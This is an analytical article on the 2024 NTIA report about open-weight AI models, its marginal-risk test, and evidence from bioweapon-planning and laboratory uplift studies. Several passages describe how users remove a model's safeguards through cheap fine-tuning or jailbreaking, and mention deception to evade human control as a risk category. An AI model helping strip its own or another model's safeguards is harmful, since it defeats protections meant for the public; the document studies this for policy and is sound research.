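# The absence of documented catastrophic misuse in the 2024 NTIA review of open-weight AI models and in later US policy

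## Open-weight models and the review the White House ordered

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is a report to the US President by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It is about whether the government should restrict developers from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download. NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. By then, nobody had documented such a model contributing to mass casualties or comparable damage, and companies and advocates used that absence, or weaker versions of it, to argue against restrictions. The strength of their argument depends on exactly what was absent, and people used "no evidence of harm" to mean several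 different things in 2024.

### What release does

An AI model's weights are the many numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on a great many examples and adjust the numbers until the outputs meet some objective. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating it. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer access through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had all released some by 2024, though not always their most advanced ones.

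NTIA traced three consequences to release. The first is that users can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, or compress it, or merge it with other models, all with far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. They can also remove the developer's safeguards. In a 2023 experiment that NTIA cites, Gade and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for under $200 while preserving the model's performance. Users can also add abilities that a developer deliberately left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model for biological design, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

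Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to see how people use it, moderate that use or withdraw access. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have copies can pass them on. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could take anything down. Release is therefore irreversible for practical purposes. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI said that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that this would have been impossible had the hackers been running their own copies. Because these hackers were using closed models, NTIA also noted that adversaries may turn to closed models even when open-weight ones are available.

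Finally, people can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. But criminals get the same privacy, and NTIA noted that local use limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model generally has no logs to search for signs of misuse, which limits what a lack of reported cases can show.

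Closed models can also be misused. Users can "jailbreak" them (get forbidden answers with carefully worded prompts), and some APIs permit fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model can filter requests and screen fine-tuning data, and these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

### The order and its definition

The review began with President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, Biden wrote that publishing the weights of a "dual-use foundation model" could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to consult the public and report to him with policy recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks from users who fine-tune models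 or remove their safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model set the scope of the review. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Executive Order 14110*.

Under section 3(k) of the order, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that

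1. has broad training data and generally learns by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
2. contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
3. is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
4. performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

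The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control by deception. A model with such a dangerous ability meets the definition even if it has safeguards, which is a sensible rule for models whose safeguards users can remove.

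The definition depends on what a model could do, so a model can meet it without having harmed anyone. It also fits the models of 2024 awkwardly. NTIA treated Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B as dual-use foundation models, while holding that no current model gave would-be weapon makers more help than the Internet did. If that is right, these models did not substantially lower the barrier to such weapons. They might still have qualified through their cyber abilities, or through abilities that some easy modification would unlock, but NTIA did not check this model by model. It used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it noted that not every foundation model displays dual-use abilities. In practice, size mostly determined which models it treated as dual-use.

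The agency used a minimum of 10 billion parameters but acknowledged that size was a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below the minimum but outperformed Llama 2 70B, a model nearly nine times as large, on a number of benchmarks. Evo, with 7 billion parameters, was also too small, and no text-to-image model above 10 billion had openly available weights. Section 4.2 of the order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of computing power used in training, but this determined when developers had to report to the government, not which models were under review.

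### The consultation

NTIA opened the consultation with a Federal Register notice on 26 February 2024, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and accepted comments until 27 March. It asked nine questions, most with several parts. The first was how to define "widely available", a phrase that Biden's order leaves undefined. NTIA asked whether 10,000 recipients would count, or a million, or only open publication, and it settled on release to the public, by download or otherwise. It also asked commenters to estimate how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, to compare the risks of public and private weights, and to say whether anyone can regain control over weights that have already spread.

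NTIA did not ask for documented cases of misuse in any of its questions. The closest was question 2(d), about novel ways in which states or other actors "could use" widely available weights to create security risks. Commenters could still submit any facts they thought relevant, and some reported harms already under way. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events, and based its findings in large part on this feedback. It published the report on 30 July 2024.

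### The finding

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring. The finding behind that choice appears three times in the report, with small differences. NTIA wrote in the summary that current evidence is not sufficient "to definitively determine" either that restrictions are warranted or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". The recommendations omit "definitively" and refer specifically to evidence on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models, other technologies and already released models make possible. The conclusion restores "definitively" and refers to evidence on both marginal risks and marginal benefits.

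The adverb matters a little, because evidence can fall short of a definitive conclusion and still favour one side. Under the wording in the recommendations, the evidence does not support a conclusion in favour of restrictions at all.

The first half of the finding concerns the present, and evidence could in principle have settled it. The second half concerns all future time, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence from 2024 could have shown that restrictions will never be appropriate. The finding therefore sounds even-handed but affects the two sides differently. Opponents of restriction could accept it without giving up anything they needed, while supporters were told that they had not yet made their case. NTIA's summary of risks and benefits is more balanced, because there the agency declined to conclude that open-weight models pose more marginal risks than benefits, or the reverse.

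NTIA's advice does not follow from its finding alone. Because the evidence was inconclusive, NTIA had to choose a default policy on other grounds, and it chose to allow release. It argued that restrictions would burden developers heavily and "should require significant evidence of risk", that a ban would cut off research that might produce the missing evidence, and that the government has a long tradition of supporting wide access to digital technologies. These reasons may be persuasive, but someone who thought developers should first have to show that a release is safe could accept the same finding and recommend the opposite policy.

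NTIA also conceded that its review offered relatively little insight into future releases. Most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arise only after a model with a dangerous ability has been released. NTIA therefore qualified its advice with the phrase "at this time".

NTIA's publicity was more favorable to open weights than its report. In a press release, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness" and advised the government to refrain from "immediately restricting" open weights. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) limited this advice to "currently available systems". The advice is much narrower than it may appear, because restrictions could do least about open-weight systems that are already available. NTIA notes in the report that restrictions work best on models whose weights are not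 yet public.

### Three claims about missing evidence

Participants in the debate over open weights often run together three statements, each of which can pass for "there is no evidence of harm":

- The null record: up to some stated date, nobody has documented a case of catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, that is, deliberate use that contributed to mass casualties or comparable damage.
- No measured uplift: studies have not found that a model makes people better at a harmful task than they would be with other help, such as a search engine.
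- Unproven marginal risk: nobody has shown that open weights add to the risk that already exists without them.

The absence of documented catastrophic misuse describes the past. Its value as evidence depends on whether anyone capable of such misuse had tried it, and on whether observers would have recognised the model's part in it. This absence does not appear in any of the three wordings of the finding.

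A finding of no measured uplift depends on which models, tasks and people the experimenters tested. NTIA went beyond what had been measured when it wrote of CBRN weapons that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with open information on the Internet. The surrounding text is more cautious. An endnote to the sentence gives Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold as a counterpoint. On the same page, NTIA says it is unclear how the weapons-related information from open-weight models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines, and warns that earlier evaluations may not have covered all the available models.

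The claim that marginal risk is unproven comes closest to NTIA's finding. GitHub, the software-hosting company, made a version of it in its comment, writing that the available evidence of marginal risk did not "substantiate government restrictions". Little can be inferred from it about the size of the risk, because if nobody has run the right comparison, the claim is true however dangerous the models are.

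Documented misuse, measured uplift and marginal risk need not occur together. Suppose a trial shows that novices do much better at a step in weapons work with an open-weight model than with a search engine. The trial has measured uplift, but the null record stands because no attack has occurred. The marginal risk of open weights could also remain unproven, if a closed model with easily bypassed safeguards would have helped the novices just as much. Or suppose an attacker uses an open-weight model to look up facts available in any library, and many people die. The null record is over, but no study has found uplift, and an opponent of restrictions could still say, perhaps correctly, that the open weights added nothing.

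The claim that nobody has shown open weights add risk should be limited to certain kinds of misuse. It is defensible for CBRN weapons, and NTIA called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear. But NTIA reported that people were already using open-weight models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, that these models lowered the barrier to making such images, and that providers of closed models could more easily prevent this use. It also cited work by Kapoor and colleagues on why open-weight models increase the marginal risk of non-consensual imagery in particular. Most of the image models involved were too small to count as dual-use foundation models, so a literal reading of the order could exclude them. Even so, the unqualified claim was hard to square with NTIA's own report from the day it was published.

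## How the report decided which risks counted

NTIA's advice depends heavily on its definition of marginal risk, because it found the evidence on that risk insufficient. The definition compared open weights with closed models and with "other technologies more generally", and NTIA defined marginal benefits in the same way. Biden's order had asked about open weights specifically, so NTIA needed to separate the problems that a policy on open weights could address from the problems of AI in general. It also wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

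### Three comparisons

Under NTIA's test, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for dual-use foundation models with closed weights.
2. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for technology other than AI, such as Internet search engines, and greater than for AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
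3. The risk comes from models whose weights will become public in the future, over and above the risk from open-weight models that are already out.

NTIA also called for comparing future models with those already released, though its one-sentence definition does not mention this. A restriction can do little about weights that have already spread, so a government considering one should look at whether future models will present "substantially greater" marginal risks than existing ones. NTIA added that this comparison matters most for policies that limit the availability of weights. It matters less for measures such as tighter controls on the sale of laboratory supplies, which would help against whatever models people already have.

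A risk has to meet every condition, so it counts only if it exceeds the risk from the most dangerous alternative. Even if a new open-weight model gives an attacker far more help than any search engine does, its risk does not count when a closed model or an older open-weight model gives the same help.

The comparison with smaller models also makes it harder for a risk to count, though less obviously. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for this comparison in a comment that NTIA quotes in a footnote, arguing that controlling the spread of smaller models would be much harder, "if not impossible". That is a fair argument against restricting only the large ones. But as small models improve, the baseline includes more harm, and less of it counts against large models. Non-consensual sexual imagery is the clearest case. Most of the image models involved are small,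 so on a literal reading of NTIA's conditions, a larger open-weight model that did the same damage would present no marginal risk. NTIA discussed this harm anyway, which suggests that it did not apply its own conditions very strictly.

### Where the test came from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already taken this approach, asking what additional risk open models create relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". About half of its 25 authors worked at universities. The others included employees of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers. It is dated 27 February 2024, within days of NTIA's call for comments, and its authors linked it to the consultation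 in a post for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Bommasani and others also submitted the definition to NTIA in a comment, and NTIA's wording is very close to theirs. Their definition does not name smaller or already released models as baselines, but "other relevant reference points" could include both.

The paper contains a fuller procedure than NTIA's conditions. Anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse should

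1. identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or criminal law;
4. give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add in view of that risk and those defences;
5. assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with AI; and
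6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it on each of the six steps. Only the study by Thiel and colleagues, on child sexual abuse material, addressed every step in full. It established that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums studied, showed that most of the computer-generated images came from the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, and reviewed the available defences and their weaknesses. The studies of voice cloning and intimate imagery received partial credit for their evidence of marginal risk, and the studies of phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons received none. In the disinformation study, for example, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not analyse the cost of distributing it,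 which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely to be much larger.

The scores support the view that researchers had shown little about marginal risk by early 2024, but not that the risk was small. The paper states that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on its own to demonstrate added risk. It also scored studies whether or not they compared open models with anything, so it marked some down for omitting a comparison that their researchers may never have meant to make. It scored only one study for each kind of misuse, and the voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before any of the models in dispute.

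Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for malicious searches, and the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security researcher's. For digitally altered intimate images, they found "considerable marginal risk", because users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then easily use the result, and there had been real victims. The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved enormously since,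 so anyone who relies on the rating now has to justify those assumptions again.

NTIA kept only the comparisons from Kapoor and colleagues' framework. Its conditions do not cover how well existing defences work, how easily defenders could adapt, or which assumptions the answer rests on, although it discussed some of these points elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues had also warned that their framework was incomplete as a basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for unforeseen risks. NTIA addressed the first gap by also assessing marginal benefits.

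### Phishing and biological weapons

In its discussion of cyberattacks and weapons, NTIA provided most of the material needed to check each harm against the conditions, but it did not go through the conditions one by one.

In phishing, a criminal sends messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. NTIA thought that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights add in the near term. Only closed developers can monitor for phishing, but it is uncertain how much this helps, because a request for a polite message from a bank looks a lot like honest office work. Still, phishing probably counts as a risk that open weights increase compared with closed models.

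Comparing open models with older technology is harder. Criminals wrote phishing emails before language models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the filters in email services and operating systems apply to such emails whoever wrote them. Hazell's phishing study, which they scored, did not analyze whether open models could help criminals get past these filters. Open models might still add risk by increasing the number of attacks. NTIA raised the possibility that attacks on a larger scale could overwhelm law enforcement, but it offered no measurement.

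Phishing is excluded, if it was not already, when the baseline includes small models and models already released. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters can write a convincing email, and by the middle of 2024 anyone could download several such models. A new release would add to the risk only if it did something that the existing models could not, such as running an entire fraud from the choice of victim to the theft. NTIA's own conditions would therefore probably exclude the cyber risk that it thought might be the most significant in the near term.

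NTIA did not count help with biological weapons as a risk of the models of 2024, because it saw no uplift over the Internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments that supported this view, and added that access to information might not be a major barrier to such an attack. NTIA agreed that somebody still has to produce the pathogen, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It did not settle how future open models would compare with closed ones, calling the difference between jailbreaking a future closed model and modifying an open one "unclear". It also did not settle whether future releases would add risk beyond existing ones, but suggested that models trained on confidential or specially selected data, or models much better at reasoning through many steps, might do so.

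Because NTIA put the burden of proof on restriction, an undecided comparison leads to much the same advice as a finding that the harm does not meet the conditions.

The cut-off at 10 billion parameters also causes a problem for biological design tools, which are specialised models that help people understand or design biological material such as DNA sequences. NTIA noted that these tools could produce new information, whereas language models mostly repeat what is already available, and that tools above the cut-off were only beginning to appear. It therefore said that sufficiently capable tools of any size belonged in the discussion. Read literally, however, its conditions place small tools in the baseline, so a large tool that was as dangerous as an existing small one would appear to add no risk.

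OpenAI later made the kind of comparison the report's test calls for, on biological knowledge. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. Judged by these results alone, gpt-oss-120b would have added almost nothing to what either closed models or existing open models could do. Yet the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. High scores don't establish that a model could successfully help with a weapon, but they show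 that a model can be highly capable even when it differs little from existing ones.

### A baseline that rises

Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If a developer may add 10% to the existing risk because 10% is not "substantially greater", then eight such releases in a row will all pass and together will more than double the risk (1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.1). Closed models also raise the baseline as they improve. Only the comparison with search engines and other non-AI technology stays roughly fixed, and it cannot stop the process, because a risk that exceeds that baseline must still exceed the others to count.

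The baseline also changes quickly. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Several groups have made this objection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, compares the problem to a boiling frog and calls for a stable threshold of tolerable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, makes the same point about open weights, that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, names two baselines for measuring risk. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI systems, for instance with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline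 includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable. NTIA's conditions include both baselines, but a risk has to exceed both, so the more permissive baseline determines whether it counts.

The shifting baseline is a problem over many releases, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises a difficulty that applies even to a single release. At least six of the AI company safety policies it studied referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own would add little to the total risk. The paper argues that for misuse this holds only if criminals know about the rival's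 model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues judged the first two assumptions questionable and the last one unlikely. The same doubts apply to open weights, because a new release that is no more capable than an old one can still add risk if it is better known, easier to run, or good at different parts of the task. If the government based NTIA's comparison of future with existing models on capability alone, it would miss much of this added risk.

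A blunter critic, in the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, compares an AI developer to a laboratory with poor security that runs a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, and asks whether any other field excuses a danger because others are dangerous too. In the comments, the critic rejects the idea that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In the critic's counterexample, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The total chance is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer stops, so each developer's marginal contribution is about 3 percentage points, some 31 times smaller than the total. A developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller when the others are more dangerous. The post is about building dangerous AI, but the calculation is the same for releasing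 it.

Other fields use relative tests. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. They also mention biosecurity research, where people may consider one more laboratory working on a virus a low risk if several already do. But biosecurity research operates under strict oversight, and a transport regulator can expect the existing system to be tolerably safe. Williams and colleagues think an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. A relative test works when somebody has already made sure the baseline is acceptable, which nobody had done for open-weight models in 2024.

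Defenders of marginal risk argue that absolute risk is very hard to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, while people can measure the difference between two models. Williams and colleagues accept this and call the general approach sensible. Another defence, which the *International AI Safety Report* gives alongside the objection, is that if society's defences improve as fast as capabilities spread, each release may add little risk and the total need not grow. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for this by including the ease of defence in their framework. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone is building the defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many such measures as early in development or not systematically evaluated, and the known spending on them as small compared with overall investment in AI.

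Another argument for counting only added risk is that blocking a release that adds none loses its benefits and protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools and closed models for this reason, since an open model that only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. But it acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model afterwards. It therefore proposes "delta evaluation triggers", which appear to be defined changes that would prompt new tests. It also criticizes most evaluations for still not measuring models against these baselines systematically. Two years after NTIA adopted the test, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open over closed models as unclear, citing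 Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper.

NTIA anticipated part of this problem. It wrote that, under its approach, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model," and that the government should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. This caveat is right, but the three conditions do not enforce it. An open model exactly as unsafe as those already available has no marginal risk, so it passes however dangerous they all are. To act on the caveat, a government would need to measure total risk, or at least use a baseline that it does not update with every release.

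The comparison between future and existing releases also explains why NTIA conceded that evidence for a restriction might come only after release. Research on public models can establish the baseline but cannot measure what the next model will add. NTIA therefore proposed to watch for "leading indicators", including the capabilities of the best closed models, since open models would probably show similar abilities within months or years. This proposal conflicts with the comparison between open and closed weights, because a dangerous ability in a closed model suggests that future open-weight models may have it too, but also raises the baseline those models must exceed before their risk counts. A government can avoid the conflict only if it knows how well the closed model's safeguards keep the ability away from people who would misuse it, and NTIA called the comparison between open and closed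 models unclear for biological weapons.

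## What misuse had been documented, and what experiments had measured

To apply its test, NTIA had accounts of what people had done with open-weight models and experiments on whether AI models help people with dangerous tasks. It had experiments related to weapons but reported no misuse of open-weight models for that purpose. It did report a great deal of misuse to make sexual imagery, most of it with models too small to meet the definition in Biden's order.

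### Weapons: a claim without a study

NTIA claimed that no current model offers uplift on CBRN tasks compared with open information on the Internet. This is the report's most sweeping statement about evidence, and NTIA cited no study for it. The endnote to that claim, number 49, contains only the AlphaFold counterpoint and a link to Google DeepMind's page about the program. NTIA did not explain how AlphaFold relates to weapons. If it meant that AlphaFold gives people something they could not find on the Internet, the claim has an exception that appears only in the endnote.

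*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an experiment at RAND, an American policy research organisation, on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. This was the best evidence NTIA had on the question, but NTIA cited it only for hedged statements, in four nearby endnotes, and cited nothing for its confident statement. Two of the endnotes are attached to caveats about the comparison with search engines and about gaps in earlier evaluations. A third is attached to the statement that language models can reproduce existing weapons-related information. The fourth is attached to the statement that changes to an open model are hard to monitor, for which the experiment is an odd source because it did not include modified models.

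### The RAND experiment

Mouton and colleagues asked researchers to play non-state attackers in four scenarios, which ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. They formed twelve teams of three and suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. In each scenario, one team had only the Internet, while two others also had one of two language models, identified only as LLM A and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

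Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work and the security experts whether the operation would. They discussed their scores and revised them. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a "viability" score, using the geometric mean (the square root of the product), so that a plan strong in one respect and hopeless in the other scores low. A plan with 5 for operations and 1 for biology gets 2.2, for example, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0. The viability scores came out as follows:

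| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in nearly two-thirds of such experiments. The experts rated none of the plans as satisfactory.

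Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023, but their data don't rule out that the models helped. They estimated that twelve teams were enough to detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many to detect one of 0.22. The scores in the table imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would be substantial, since the average plan without a model scored 3.5. Near the end, Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

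Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than which tools it had. Teams using LLM A scored from 2.37 to 5.11. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams in the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans placed last and third from last among all fifteen. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, that score seems to have come from diligent reading of the academic literature rather than from getting past the model's safeguards. Only four experts scored this plan, and it did not go through the discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

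The main worry about open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards, but the experiment tested two models with their safeguards in place. This is its most serious limitation for a decision about open weights. The teams received advice on jailbreaking, but LLM A still refused many detailed questions, and most of its users turned to search engines instead. Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why those teams scored about the same as the teams without a model. They did not test fine-tuned models or models without guardrails, though they noted that future versions of such models might be both more capable and less restricted. The experiment also covered only planning, not laboratory work, which would probably be harder.

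Mouton and colleagues also cited the Global Terrorism Database, which covers the past fifty years and contains 209,706 attacks, 36 of them involving a biological weapon. That is about 0.02 percent, though they reported 0.0001 percent. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. Biological terrorism was therefore already extremely rare, and mostly unsuccessful, before language models were available.

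NTIA told the President in July 2024 that no current model offered uplift. This claim covered all CBRN tasks and every model then available, about a year after Mouton and colleagues chose the two they tested. The US government was only beginning to study whether models help with laboratory work. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, wrote that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since that same month how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

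### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The first large test of hands-on work came later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its trial as the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices in this kind of biology. Earlier laboratory experiments had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

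Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a kind of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes, not a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the Internet and 76 to use the Internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants got safety training and some practice with language models, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

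The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a person completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

With only nine completions in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so it does not show that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The range of uncertainty was again wide, from 0.74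 to 2.62, and the probability that the effect was positive was about 85%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

Other results from Hong and colleagues also favored the group with language models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. The difference in growing cells became statistically significant when they counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

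The models fell short mainly in helping people assemble DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with language models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help rather than "no uplift", but were unlikely to have made them several times more successful. Five people finished the central tasks without any language model, which shows that some beginners can do so with the Internet and a well-stocked laboratory. The trial was not designed to test whether people with laboratory training would gain more or less from a model than these novices did. The models it tested are now more than a year old.

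Hong and colleagues did not compare open models with closed ones. Participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs, called safety classifiers, that screen for dangerous requests. In that respect, they were closer to the position of someone with an open-weight model than the RAND teams had been. OpenAI's own tests in August 2025 found that the best open models were close to its best closed model on biological knowledge, which suggests that novices with those open models would have done about as well.

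### Better answers on a computer

Experiments done on a computer gave different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were far more accurate at answering biology questions and writing code than novices with only the Internet. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The only exception was a benchmark of long-form virology questions, where the novices without models did slightly better (0.582 against 0.534), a difference that could be due to chance.

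Part of the explanation is probably that a novice at a computer can pass on the model's answer. Novices with models often scored close to what the models scored alone, as one would expect if they were mostly doing this. Laboratory work leaves more for the person to do, and the participants in Hong's trial had to recognise what to ask, judge whether the answer was right, and then carry out the work by hand over several weeks.

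The computer-based results are worrying if an attacker's main obstacle is getting good information. NTIA suggested that the main obstacle is the hands-on work, and in that case the laboratory trial, which found a much smaller effect, is the better guide. Either way, NTIA's claim is no longer true of current models if it covers answering questions and designing things on a computer. These later experiments don't show that the claim was false in July 2024, because none of them tested the models of that time.

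### Cyberattacks: one case, told twice

For cyberattacks, NTIA had an actual crime to report, but it described the role of Meta's Llama 2 inconsistently. It wrote in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download other people's work login credentials, and in endnote 55 that the model "has already helped" attackers design tools for that purpose. Both statements rest on one February 2024 article on the technology news site ZDNET, which attributes the story to CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company.

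CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* quotes CrowdStrike's own finding that throughout 2023 generative AI "was rarely observed supporting malicious" computer operations. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CRN that attackers had occasionally experimented with these tools, though not to write malware or exploit software flaws. His example was someone asking for a script to extract the account IDs from a company's Microsoft cloud. This may well be the Llama 2 incident. If it is, "login credentials" probably overstates what the attackers obtained, because an account ID is not enough to log in without a password or other proof of identity.

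CrowdStrike (2024) also listed the exploitation of generative AI among the biggest threats it expected that year. NTIA repeated the company's one example of criminals using an open-weight model, which is accurate as far as anyone knows, but left out how rarely the company had seen anything like it.

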